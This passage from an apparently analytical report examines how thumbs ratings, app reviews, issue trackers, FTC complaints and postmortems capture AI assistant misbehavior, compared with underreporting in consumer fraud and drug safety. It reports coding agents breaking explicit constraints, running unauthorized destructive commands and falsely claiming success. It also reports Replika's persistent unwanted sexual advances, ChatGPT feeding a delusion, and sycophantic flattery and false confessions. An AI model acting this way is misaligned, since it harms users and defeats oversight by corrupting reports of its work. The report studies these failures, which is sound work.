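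OpenAI has used the same kind of guess on a far larger scale. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the feedback figures that National Review quoted, GPT-5 read the user's next message and labeled the interaction good, bad or unknown. Interactions labeled good outnumbered those labeled bad by about three to one in late 2024 and by more than four to one by July 2025, which looks like steady improvement.

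The appendix reports low agreement on these labels, which is a reason for caution. Three people did the same labeling task on 149 messages, and their agreement was 0.13 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.22) on a version of kappa for several annotators. GPT-5 agreed with the most common human label at a kappa of 0.14. The annotators saw the users' messages but not the assistant's answers, which made the task harder and may partly explain why Liu, Zhang and Choi, who read whole conversations, agreed much better. Chatterji and colleagues call the labels noisy but kept the measure because they consider satisfaction inherently hard to infer from text.

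They also compared the labels with about 60,000 thumbs ratings. After a thumbs-up, GPT-5 was 9.5 times as likely to label the next message good as bad. After a thumbs-down, the two labels were about equally likely. So the measure correctly identifies most satisfied users but is close to chance for dissatisfied ones.

Because 86% of the ratings were thumbs-up, even a low error rate on satisfied users produces many wrong labels. If the message after each of 1,000 ratings received a clear label, the 860 thumbs-up would produce about 82 "bad" labels and the 140 thumbs-down about 70. More than half of the interactions labeled "bad" would involve a user who had just clicked thumbs-up. People who rate and then keep typing are unusual, so the proportions may differ for other users.

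Constant random labeling errors can't create a trend by themselves, but a changing mix of conversations can, as with thumbs ratings. Conversations the study classed as self-expression, including talk about relationships and feelings, grew as a share of use and had a good-to-bad ratio above 7, compared with 2.7 for technical help.

### Interruptions and pushback in coding sessions

Coding sessions leave clearer evidence than chat, since the log records what the agent did and the user can run the result. The *SWE-chat* data cover almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects, whose developers chose to share their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%. The pushback included corrections, rejections and reports that something had failed.

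Despite these numbers, the automated grader gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100, and human annotators scored a smaller sample similarly. Objecting seems to be a normal part of getting the work done. Baumann and colleagues call the most common kind of user in the data an "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects the details. The users in the data are early adopters working in public, and they may well be fussier than the average user.

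*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses an automated reader to identify pushback, which it defines as the person correcting the agent, rejecting or reverting its work, stopping it midway, or changing the plan because of what it did. Giving the next step, answering the agent's question or asking for an explanation doesn't count. The reader must also consider what the agent had just done and not go by tone alone, so a polite "could you put that file back?" would count but an angry message about a slow internet connection would not.

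Tang and colleagues used developers' pushback to identify what agents do wrong. They combined *SWE-chat* sessions with other public logs to get 20,574 sessions, and had GPT-5.4 extract episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. A second pass removed 46% of the extracted episodes. In a trial batch, the model had often flagged episodes based on its own assessment of the agent's conduct, although the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. Human annotators reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. An episode can fall into more than one category.

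| What the developer objected to | Share of 16,118 episodes |
|---|---|
| Agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Agent misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Agent misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Agent wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Agent misunderstood the project | 11.6% |
| Agent went beyond what was asked | 10.2% |
| Agent ran a malformed command | 2.9% |

Faulty code and malformed commands are mostly failures of skill. Breaking a constraint goes against the user's instructions, though it may be a lapse, as when an agent keeps asking for confirmation after the user has told it to stop. In more severe cases, agents ran destructive commands that nobody had authorized. Misreporting, where the agent falsely says that it finished the work or succeeded, is closest to the false flight booking. It appears in about 3,600 episodes, so users catch false claims of success, at least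 when they can see the program failing.

The table shows how often developers objected to each kind of conduct, which may be quite different from how often it occurred. Agents may exceed their instructions far more often than the 10.2% suggests if developers seldom look at the extra changes. Tang and colleagues deliberately left out cases where a developer silently discarded the work or fixed it by hand. The log showed a resolution in only 9.3% of the episodes they did count. For the rest, a reader can't tell whether the agent, the developer or nobody fixed the problem.

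Over time, objections became less common, but broken constraints and misreporting made up a growing share of them. That could mean agents are improving at code faster than at honesty or obedience. The growing share doesn't show that either problem became more frequent, because it would also grow if faulty code became rarer while both problems stayed equally common.

### Which misbehavior leaves a trace

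Users push back when they have something to compare the assistant's answer with. They can see that an agent changed a database they told it to leave alone, and they can run the tests it said had all passed. Logs therefore contain thousands of violated instructions and false reports of success, although anyone counting them has to separate them from ordinary bugs and users changing their minds.

Users don't complain about the same false report when they can't or don't check it. An agent might falsely claim to have reviewed a program for security holes. If the program runs, the user will probably keep the code, and the log will record an edit that persisted. If a hole causes trouble months later, the complaint may appear in a different conversation or go to someone else.

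Flattery and steering are even less likely to show up, because users can't test an opinion. The satisfaction figures fit this, although they come from a different product than the disempowerment figures. On Claude, conversations about relationships had far more potential for disempowerment than those about software. Relationship conversations on ChatGPT belong to the category in which users' next messages looked most satisfied.

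## What users complain about

When arguing with an assistant doesn't help, users can complain in app-store reviews, on a coding tool's issue tracker, or to a consumer agency. Unlike a bare thumbs-down, these complaints usually include a reason.

User complaints fall into four groups. The first concerns the product, including billing, usage limits, speed and outages. The second concerns mistakes, such as a wrong date or code that doesn't run. The third concerns refusals, or a tone the user didn't want. The fourth concerns conduct against the user, and is the only group that counts as misbehavior as defined earlier. The studies below use their own categories, which match these groups only roughly.

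### Reviews of general assistants

*What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) analyzes 17,012 English reviews of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, DeepSeek and Perplexity, posted on Google Play and Apple's App Store between September 2025 and May 2026. A topic model, which is software that groups texts with similar wording, sorted the reviews into 24 topics and left 27% ungrouped. The researchers named each topic. A second program classified 37.9% of all reviews as negative.

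The largest topics were general praise (17.2%), comparisons of AI quality (11.2%) and comparisons between apps (9.4%), followed by image generation (4.8%) and voice and interface features (3.7%). The topics that fit the four groups were smaller.

| Group | Topic | Share of all reviews | Negative reviews within the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Sign-in and accounts | 3.3% (566) | 89% |
| Product | Message and chat limits | 2.4% (402) | about 62% |
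| Product | Subscriptions and pricing | 2.3% (388) | 73% |
| Product | Server errors | 1.0% (163) | 83% |
| Product | Advertising | 0.4% (65) | 91% |
| Skill, mixed with distrust | DeepSeek replying in Chinese, or coming from China | 1.5% (253) | 47% |
| Refusals or tone | None among the 20 largest topics | – | – |
| Conduct against the user | None among the 20 largest topics | – | – |

The 62% for limits comes from adding up the figures for each app. The five product topics are mostly negative, but they contain only about 1,230 of the roughly 6,450 negative reviews, or 19%. The rest are in broad topics such as comparisons and features, or in no topic, and any complaints about deception or flattery are probably among them.

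The method could easily have missed such complaints. The topic model needed at least 30 similar reviews to form a topic, so 29 reviews describing the same deception would not have formed one. The researchers then had the model merge the 63 topics it first found. They had also removed reviews of fewer than ten words, which made up two-thirds of the English reviews. Most of these were brief praise, but this filter would also have removed a review that only said "it lies to me".

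Two people also sorted 300 of the reviews by hand into 12 categories, including trust, privacy and content quality. The topic model agreed with them on 75% of the reviews about accounts but on none about trust or privacy. Login complaints share words like "phone" and "email", but there are many ways to describe feeling deceived. Hossain and colleagues therefore warn against using their topics to measure distrust.

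Even the human categories would not have separated lies from mistakes, because "Content quality" covered accuracy, made-up facts and helpfulness, and each review got only one category. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) used a language model to extract topics instead. The example topics in its prompt included "AI Performance", which covered accuracy, reliability and speed, and "Quality of Generated Content". A complaint that an assistant had lied could have fit either topic.

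The apps' ranking by share of negative reviews is also a poor measure of how the assistants behave. Claude had the highest share, at 47.7%, and Copilot the lowest, at 25.3%. Much of the reason Claude's share was higher was that people were angry about having to verify a phone number, although some of the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for topic.

### Sexual harassment by Replika

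Researchers get a better count when they look for one kind of conduct and read the matching complaints. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, did this for Replika, a chatbot that its maker, Luka, marketed as "a companion who cares". They started with 154,315 Google Play reviews from September 2017 to October 2023, then removed very short and very long ones and kept the 35,105 with negative sentiment.

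GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of the negative reviews as complaints about sexual harassment by the chatbot. The researchers read them all and rejected 240. The remaining 800 are 2.3% of the negative reviews they screened and 0.5% of the reviews they started with.

They then sorted the 800 by what had happened. A review could fall into more than one category.

| What the reviewer described | Share of 800 reviews |
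|---|---|
| Harassment, with too little detail to classify | 39.6% |
| Sexual behavior that continued after the user objected | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for photos | 13.2% |
| Sexual advances followed by an offer to sell a subscription | 11.6% |
| Failure of stop commands, downvotes or relationship settings | 10.6% |
| Advances very early in the first conversations | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role-play | 2.9% |

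These complaints are much easier to classify than wrong answers. The chatbot had ignored some users' refusals or their choice of a "brother" setting. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors. Luka may have designed the advances that led to a sales offer, rather than the model producing them on its own, but either way they went against the interests of users who wanted a friend.

Some reviewers wrote that they had repeatedly downvoted the advances and nothing had changed. If so, Luka had already received negative feedback from these users before they posted their app store reviews.

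The count of 800 is probably too low. The researchers checked the reviews that GPT-3.5 had flagged but not the more than 34,000 it hadn't. They also excluded the longest reviews to save money, and those may have described incidents in the most detail. If GPT-3.5 missed one real complaint for every review it wrongly flagged, real complaints would make up 3.0% of negative reviews rather than 2.3%. These figures exclude other misbehavior, such as flattery.

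Harassment complaints peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews, so a developer who only looked into topics above 5% would have missed them. The paper dates the peak to December 2023, but its data end in October 2023 and its timeline points to December 2022. Luka had introduced selfies from the chatbots' avatars in about September 2022 and added erotic selfies for male avatars that December. Complaints fell after Italy's data protection authority acted against the app and Luka restricted its sexual features. The reviews therefore seem to have tracked changes in the product, although press coverage also began around the peak and may have affected what people wrote.

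### Issue trackers and help forums

Coding tools have public trackers where users report faults. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) sorted issues from the trackers of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI by type of bug, root cause, symptom, and the part of the tool where the fault occurred. The study drew up categories from 200 issues per tool, then labeled the rest and added categories where needed. Adding categories later matters for rare misbehavior, because a random sample of 200 issues has a 37% chance of missing a kind of complaint that makes up one issue in 200.

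The scheme is designed to help engineers find and fix defects. If an agent falsely reports that all tests passed, the problem might be labeled as a fault in the model's reasoning or in the way the tool runs commands, but neither label would record that the agent misled its user. *Exploring the Problems, their Causes and Solutions of AI Pair Programming* (2023) took a similar approach to GitHub Copilot problems reported on GitHub and the help forum Stack Overflow. People go to these sites to get a tool working again, so they are more likely to complain about installation and crashes than about honesty.

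Complaints about conduct make up a far larger share of objections in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied than on the issue tracker. Misreporting alone accounted for more than a fifth of developers' objections in those sessions. The two sources differ in users, period and method, so the gap can't be measured exactly. But a low share of complaints about misreporting on an issue tracker is clearly weak evidence that agents report honestly.

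### Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, releases complaints to journalists on request. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reported on 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the agency received over about a year. The examples it printed date from February to July 2025. Nobody has published a full breakdown by topic, but the article describes complaints from several of the four groups. Some people couldn't cancel a subscription. Others had followed bad instructions, which left one with a sick dog and another with burned skin. Some complaints were about scams by fake ChatGPT sites, which fit none of the groups because ChatGPT wasn't involved.

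The article prints eight complaints, though it gives the number as seven. In six of them, people alleged that ChatGPT misled or manipulated someone, or fed a delusion. A mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication. A user in Virginia reported going more than 24 hours without sleep after weeks of stories about assassination plots, which the user said ChatGPT presented as real. In the other two, one person reported that ChatGPT admitted being programmed to deceive, and another mainly accused OpenAI of stealing ideas.

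Those six are about 6% of the 93 complaints, and all eight would be 9%. At least 6% of the complaints allege such conduct, since Gizmodo chose which ones to print and the remaining 85 may include others like them. The share of real cases could be lower, because the FTC had removed identifying details and the journalists could not verify any of the accounts.

FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* covers a different set of about 200 complaints, also unverified, against OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other companies. It prints nine excerpts but does not give the share of complaints on each topic. Two Claude subscribers complain about usage limits. Two people object to the replacement of GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, and one of them complains about tone, describing the newer model as less empathetic. Some complaints are about cryptocurrency services that people mistook for xAI.

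The FTC uses complaints to spot trends and decide what to investigate, but it doesn't respond to each one. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, and *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) covers its demands for information. The agency declined to give details when it confirmed the investigation, so it isn't known whether consumer complaints played any part.

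### How small the last group is

These sources support only a rough estimate that conduct against the user probably makes up a few percent of written complaints about chat products. The Replika figure, 2% to 3% of negative reviews, covers only one kind of conduct, in an app with a notorious problem. The FTC figure is higher, at 6% or more, but people are more likely to write to a government agency about something serious. Nobody has measured the share for general assistants in app stores. None of these figures measure how often assistants misbehave, because they are shares of complaints.

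The estimate also depends on where coders draw the line between misbehavior and error. One complaint in FedScoop's set comes from a ChatGPT user who had cleared its memory, the feature that stores facts between conversations. The settings showed nothing saved, yet ChatGPT later mentioned the user's name and school. When asked to delete the name, it replied that it had done so, but later recalled it again. The memory feature may have failed to erase the data, which would be a product fault. ChatGPT may also have said it deleted the name without any basis for saying so, which would be misbehavior. Both could be true, and a coder can't tell from the complaint alone. As with the false flight booking, the coder would need the conversation and a record of what the software did.

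Sometimes a complaint contains enough evidence to identify a false claim by the assistant. A user in Pennsylvania told the FTC that ChatGPT had repeatedly claimed to have contacted human support and saved all of the user's writing. The user then received mostly blank documents and fragments. If the account is accurate, the claim about the files was false, whatever the cause, and this mattered to the user.

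The same user also relied on ChatGPT's later admission that it had contacted nobody. At least four of the 17 texts printed by the two outlets cite something a chatbot "admitted" or "confessed". Such admissions are weak evidence, because an assistant that tends to agree with its user may also agree that it deceived them, or that its maker programmed it to. Sycophancy could therefore produce complaints about deceptions that never happened, and a coder who believed the confessions would count those deceptions as real.

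### Complaints that came before the tests

Complaints can be useful even though they don't measure how often an assistant misbehaves. Twice in recent years, Claude's users noticed a decline in its answers before Anthropic's own tests showed it.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the first case. On August 5, 2025, an error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Users started complaining early that month, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. Two more bugs followed on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August because the complaints kept growing.

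Anthropic's evaluations had not picked up the decline in output quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so user reports gave engineers examples they might not otherwise have been able to read. After engineers found one bug in Claude Haiku 3.5, user reports led them to roll back the same change for Opus 3. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, added Opus 3 the same day, September 12.

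The second case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users described very different symptoms depending on when they used it and which features they relied on. By April 14, the complaints had reached the business press, with Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reporting on them for Fortune. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* followed on April 23 and traced them to three changes:

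| Change | Live | What internal tests had found |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning before answering, by default | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits, which Anthropic accepted |
| A bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Nothing, despite code reviews and automated tests |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | April 16 to April 20 | No decline in several weeks of testing |

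Users disagreed with the first change, a trade-off that Anthropic had already measured. They said they would rather wait for better answers, and Anthropic reversed the decision. The second change shows more clearly that complaints can reveal problems that tests miss. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive, and some separately reported hitting their usage limits too soon, which Anthropic believes the same bug caused. Two unrelated experiments had made the bug hard for Anthropic's engineers to reproduce. For the third change, broader evaluations run during the investigation eventually showed a 3% drop on one test.

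Users can be right that answers have become worse without knowing why. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, concluded that the many complaints reflected real problems but that the models themselves did not cause them. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback through the tool or posted reproducible examples.

These cases are a selected sample, though, because companies write postmortems when they find a fault. Neither document gives the number of earlier waves of complaints for which no fault was found, so nobody can calculate how often a rise in complaints signals a real problem.

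### How much noise hid the fault

Anthropic doesn't report how many complaints it received in 2025, but it does report that the first bug initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic began to increase that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Complaints jumped on August 29, but the company didn't immediately connect them to the change.

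The effect on complaint numbers depends on how much more often people complain about an affected answer than a normal one:

relative rise in complaints = share of requests affected × (complaint ratio − 1)

Suppose people are five times as likely to complain about an affected answer. If 0.8% of requests are affected, complaints rise by 3.2%, and if 16% are affected, they rise by 64%. For a developer that normally gets 1,000 complaints a day, the smaller rise is 32 extra complaints, about the size of an ordinary day-to-day fluctuation, while the larger is 640, which would be hard to miss. Collecting data for longer makes the smaller rise easier to detect, but only if the normal complaint rate holds steady, and new features, price changes and outages all change that rate.

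The same formula suggests why complaints are less useful for detecting misbehavior. When users don't notice a deception, they complain no more than usual, so the ratio is 1 and total complaints stay the same however many requests are affected. When users enjoy being flattered, the ratio may be below 1, and complaints would fall as the flattery spread.

Users in both cases could also compare Claude with how it had worked a few weeks earlier. If a model had misled people since its release, they would have no better version to compare it with. Complaints therefore seem best suited to catching sudden changes that users can see.

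### Support tickets

Support tickets might fill some of the gaps, because users can describe what happened at length and attach the conversation. The major AI developers do not appear to publish ticket counts by topic. Anthropic's two postmortems go into unusual technical detail but do not give the number of reports or a breakdown of what people reported.

Many tickets may exist despite this lack of published figures. One of the Claude subscribers FedScoop quoted had written to Anthropic's support repeatedly and reported getting no answer. Those messages may be in the company's records, but outsiders know of them only because the subscriber also complained to someone else. Other complaints never reach the developer directly. The mother in Utah told the FTC that she couldn't find a contact number for OpenAI.

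## How many problems are never reported

To learn what share of problems people report, researchers need a separate count of problems that doesn't depend on anyone's decision to complain. No developer appears to have published such a count for an assistant, but researchers have counted problems this way among shoppers, fraud victims and medical patients. In those fields, the share that people report ranges from about four in ten to fewer than one in 2,000.

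### Dissatisfied buyers

*Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases* (Best and Andreasen, 1977) describes a phone survey of 2,419 households in 34 US cities. In early 1975, interviewers asked about recent purchases of 34 kinds of goods and services. They asked dissatisfied households what the problem was and satisfied ones how the purchase could have been better. They asked whether anyone had done anything about it only afterwards, so the survey could count problems that nobody had complained about.

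About one purchase in five had a problem other than its price, and households complained about 42.3% of these problems, nearly always to the seller. Outside bodies such as consumer agencies, courts and the Better Business Bureau (a business-sponsored complaint handler) heard about only 1.2% of all problems, including those about price. How often households complained depended on what was at stake and how easily they could make their case.

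| Comparison | Complained about |
|---|---|
| Costly problem with an expensive purchase | 58.1% |
| Minor problem with an inexpensive purchase | 31.7% |
| Obvious fault, mentioned without prompting | 66.1% |
| Matter of judgment, mentioned without prompting | 42.2% |
| Expensive product bought on long-term credit | 59.0% |
| Expensive product bought with cash | 48.4% |
| Appliance repair | 65.5% |
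| Medical or dental care | 32.7% |

Obvious faults take less effort to complain about, because a buyer can show the seller a broken toaster but has to argue that a toy is badly designed. Buyers also had more reason to expect a remedy for obvious faults, since sellers settled 61.6% of those complaints to the buyer's satisfaction, compared with 50.0% of complaints about matters of judgment. Credit buyers complained more, perhaps because they could withhold money they still owed. Best and Andreasen suggest that deference kept people from complaining about doctors and lawyers. Users who take an assistant for an expert might hold back for the same reason.

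The survey classed misrepresentation, the category closest to deception, as a matter of judgment. Going by the published figures, households complained about roughly 38% of these cases, compared with about three-quarters of billing and clerical errors. The survey covered only problems that buyers noticed, so it left out defects they can hardly detect, such as unnecessary surgery.

In *Consumer Complaints and Business Response* (1976), a working paper on the same survey, Andreasen and Best found that the most active 28% of complainers made 53% of the complaints, so the complaints did not come from just a handful of habitual complainers. But households of high social and economic status complained about 99 of every 1,000 purchases, compared with 61 for households of low status, partly because low-status households described fewer problems.

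Consumer Scotland's more recent *Consumer detriment in Scotland* reports a much higher figure, with eight in ten consumers who experienced detriment taking action. "Taking action" can include more than complaining, and detriment suggests a problem that people already regard as harmful, whereas Best and Andreasen also counted improvements suggested by satisfied buyers. Shopping has also changed in 50 years. The two figures therefore show how much a reporting rate depends on which problems researchers count, not that people have become twice as likely to complain.

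### Fraud victims

The FTC sponsored surveys in 2005, 2011 and 2017 that asked people about frauds they had experienced. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) found that victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of cases. Only 4.8% of victims complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau.

Complaint rates varied widely by type of fraud. About 61% of victims billed for something they had never agreed to buy complained to someone, as did 58% of those who paid for something that never arrived, but fewer than 20% of victims of fraudulent computer repairs did. A sham repair is harder to notice than a missing delivery, because the victim may believe that the computer now works better.

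Victim records from law enforcement cases can be used to check reporting rates without relying on memory. *What Determines Consumer Complaints?* (Raval, 2016) compares the number of victims in four cases with the number of complaints in the FTC's Consumer Sentinel database.

| Case | Victims | Complaints | Victims per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum Trust | 69,576 | 510 | 136 |
| WinFixer | 304,493 | 1,062 | 287 |
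| Ideal Financial | 2,010,169 | 1,403 | 1,433 |
| "Case B" | 12,311,307 | 4,271 | 2,883 |

Even the highest of these rates, 0.7%, is far below Anderson's 4.8%. Anderson's figure includes complaints to local police, and some people may wrongly remember having complained. The frauds also differ, and reporting varies by type of fraud. In Anderson's data, about 20% of debt-relief victims complained to an agency or a Better Business Bureau, compared with fewer than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product.

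*What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior* (Raval) found higher complaint rates in areas with more victims. But *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2020) found that people in heavily minority areas complained much less, even after accounting for how many victims lived there. An agency that ranked neighborhoods by complaints alone would underestimate the harm in those areas.

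### Side effects of medicines

Drug regulators collect voluntary reports of suspected side effects, mostly from health professionals and increasingly from patients. To estimate how many side effects go unreported, researchers monitor a group of patients closely, count the side effects, and check how many were reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median estimate was that 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%.

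Even that middle range is too wide to estimate the number of reactions from the number of reports. If 82% of reactions go unreported, 100 reports represent about 560 reactions, but if 98% do, they represent 5,000.

Drug reactions aren't always reported more often when they are serious. In five studies of general practice, the median unreported share fell from 95% for all reactions to 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was 95% for serious reactions. Individual studies vary more. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, cites a Canadian study in which the national program had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. At one Australian center, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions.

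Newer studies have not produced a better figure. *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions*, a 2026 study from China, found 160 reactions to cancer drugs through active monitoring and 50 through voluntary reports over the same period. The gap was much larger for mild reactions (95 and 15) than for severe ones (20 and 15). *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, also from 2026, still describes the extent of underreporting as unknown.

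Some adverse drug reactions go unreported because nobody recognized them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* found 55 health professionals who had never reported one, and 43 of them said they would have if they had ever suspected one. Close monitoring can find reactions that the treating staff missed. A figure like 94% therefore depends on both how often people notice reactions and how often they report them, while Best and Andreasen's 42.3% is a percentage of problems that people had already noticed.

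### Finding a harm without counting it

Regulators keep these systems because a few reports can reveal a harm that nobody was looking for. A clinical trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a reaction that affects one person in 10,000, but once millions take the drug, even a low reporting rate can produce dozens of reports.

The number of reports doesn't show how often a drug reaction occurs. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns that a reported event may have had another cause or been reported twice, and that publicity and time on the market affect whether people report. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* adds that the reporting database doesn't contain the number of people who took each drug, so analysts can't calculate a rate.

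Analysts instead compare drugs with one another, often using the proportional reporting ratio:

proportional reporting ratio = share of one drug's reports that mention a reaction ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

Suppose 5% of the reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports about other drugs. The ratio is 5, which is a reason to investigate. The ratio stays the same if people report only one in twenty reactions of every kind, because all the counts shrink equally. But if newspapers link the new drug to liver failure, people will report more of those cases and the ratio will rise even though the drug has not changed. A large number of reports about another reaction to the drug can also hide a problem by making liver failure a smaller share of the drug's reports.

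A developer could compare complaints about its models in the same way. If the share of complaints accusing a model of falsely claiming to have finished a task were five times as high for one model as for the others, that would justify reading the conversations. An unpopular usage limit could mask the difference by adding hundreds of unrelated complaints.

### Leaving instead of complaining

A dissatisfied customer can also switch to another seller. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". As Best and Andreasen point out, a buyer who leaves gets no compensation, and the seller doesn't learn what it did wrong.

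In their survey, people responded to 6.4% of problems only by exit, meaning they stopped buying the product or switched firms. They did this most often when they could tolerate the loss and avoid it next time. Among people who did anything about a disappointing cosmetic, about half complained and half only stopped buying it. With home repairs, about nine in ten of those who acted complained, since switching firms would not fix the problem.

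A poor answer from an assistant is usually more like the cosmetic. The user may have paid nothing for it and can ask a rival the same question within a minute, as some people interviewed by Sharma, Zhang and colleagues did. Easy switching should therefore reduce complaints, although nobody seems to have measured the effect for assistants. The developer may see fewer active users but can't tell from the drop whether people left because of a lie, a price rise or a better competitor.

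Some users can't easily switch assistants. Their employer may have chosen the tool, or the assistant may have stored months of their personal details. Others are attached to a particular model, which may be why two people complained to the FTC instead of moving to a competitor when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. Complaints may therefore over-represent people who are tied to a product.

### Where a harmed user can report

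Someone harmed by an assistant in 2026 can use the product's feedback tools, write to the developer's support team, or submit the case to a public collection such as the AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit maintains largely from news coverage. In the US, they can also complain to the FTC.

California has a reporting channel specifically for AI. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to accept reports of "critical safety incidents". Both developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and members of the public can file confidentially through its portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a report to include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether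 it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

Developers must report incidents, but reporting is optional for the public. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that developers must notify the office within 15 days, and gives loss of control and malicious misuse as examples of what they must report. The deadline is 24 hours for an imminent threat, and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says that this report goes to law enforcement.

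Ordinary users can therefore file reports, but most of what this report calls misbehavior would not qualify. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The definition of a critical safety incident covers deception only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A false flight booking or flattery that ends a marriage falls far short of either definition.

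CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain companies' incident reports through records requests. The office will share them with the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027 it will also publish a report on the incidents reported to it, but even a complete list would not cover everyday deception.

### What carries over to assistants

Few people click thumbs-down, even though it takes far less effort than returning a product. The Google coding logs described earlier give a rough upper limit on how often developers reported bad turns this way. Developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, while an automated check classed 7% of turns, or about 2,500, as negative. Even if every rating had been a thumbs-down on one of those negative turns, developers would have flagged only about 8% of them.

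Part of the reason may be that people complain more when they expect a remedy. Buyers in 1975 complained to get a refund, a replacement or a repair, but a thumbs-down brings none of these. Telling a coding agent that it broke something may get the fault fixed immediately, and the programmers in *SWE-chat* objected in almost half of their turns. If so, users who want a better answer will mostly ask for one in the conversation, and a developer who counts only clicks will miss them.

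Making it easier to report problems increases the number of reports, but only to a limited extent. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2025) found that completed online complaints rose by 28% when the FTC redesigned its fraud-reporting website in 2020, mainly because more people who started the form finished it. The same increase would raise Anderson's 4.8% to about 6%. Easier reporting can also change the mix of complaints. The European drug database received many more reports after legal changes in 2012, and the German study attributes the increase mainly to non-serious reactions reported by people who were not health professionals.

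Developers have an advantage over drug regulators because they know how many conversations took place and may have kept the text. They could estimate a reporting rate by grading a random sample of conversations for misbehavior and counting how many of the bad ones contained a thumbs-down, a correction or a complaint. Sharma, McCain and colleagues did not publish what share of harmful conversations in ordinary Claude traffic had user ratings.

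The 1975 complaint rates apply best to faults that users can see, such as a deleted file. The drug studies are a closer comparison for flattery or a hidden failure because they include harms that nobody recognized. But a patient with an unrecognized side effect may still feel ill and see a doctor who identifies the cause, and an assistant's praise for a bad business plan gives the user no such symptom to report.

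## Viral screenshots and public outrage

Some users who catch an assistant misbehaving skip the company's feedback tools and post a screenshot publicly on a site such as X or Reddit. A few of these posts end up in the news. But people post only certain kinds of failure, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how often and in what ways assistants act against their users.

### From a failure to a viral post

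A failure spreads most easily if it fits in one image and a stranger can understand it without reading the rest of the conversation. It also helps if the failure is shocking or funny. The user has to be willing to share it, and many won't be if the conversation includes a medical question, their employer's code or an embarrassing request.

A chatbot that praises Hitler meets all these conditions, while flattery usually meets none. Weeks of mild encouragement for a bad business plan contain no outrageous sentence, and the user would have to realize the advice was bad and admit to having believed it. The false flight booking falls in between. The confirmation message looks ordinary, so the traveler would have to explain what went wrong.

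Even striking failures rarely go viral. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts in which users seemed to show an AI system deceiving or disobeying them. They counted 698 separate incidents and described only 14 (2%) as viral. They expect their collection to over-represent dramatic behavior, users with the technical knowledge to recognize it, and workplaces where confidentiality rules don't prevent sharing.

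### What twelve screenshots can mean

CTV News reports that OpenAI has passed one billion active users. At that scale, even a very rare failure can produce a steady supply of screenshots. Suppose an assistant has 1.2 billion weekly users who each have ten conversations a week, for a total of 12 billion. The rates below are invented.

| | Shocking failure | Dull failure that some users notice | Harm that nobody recognizes |
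|---|---|---|---|
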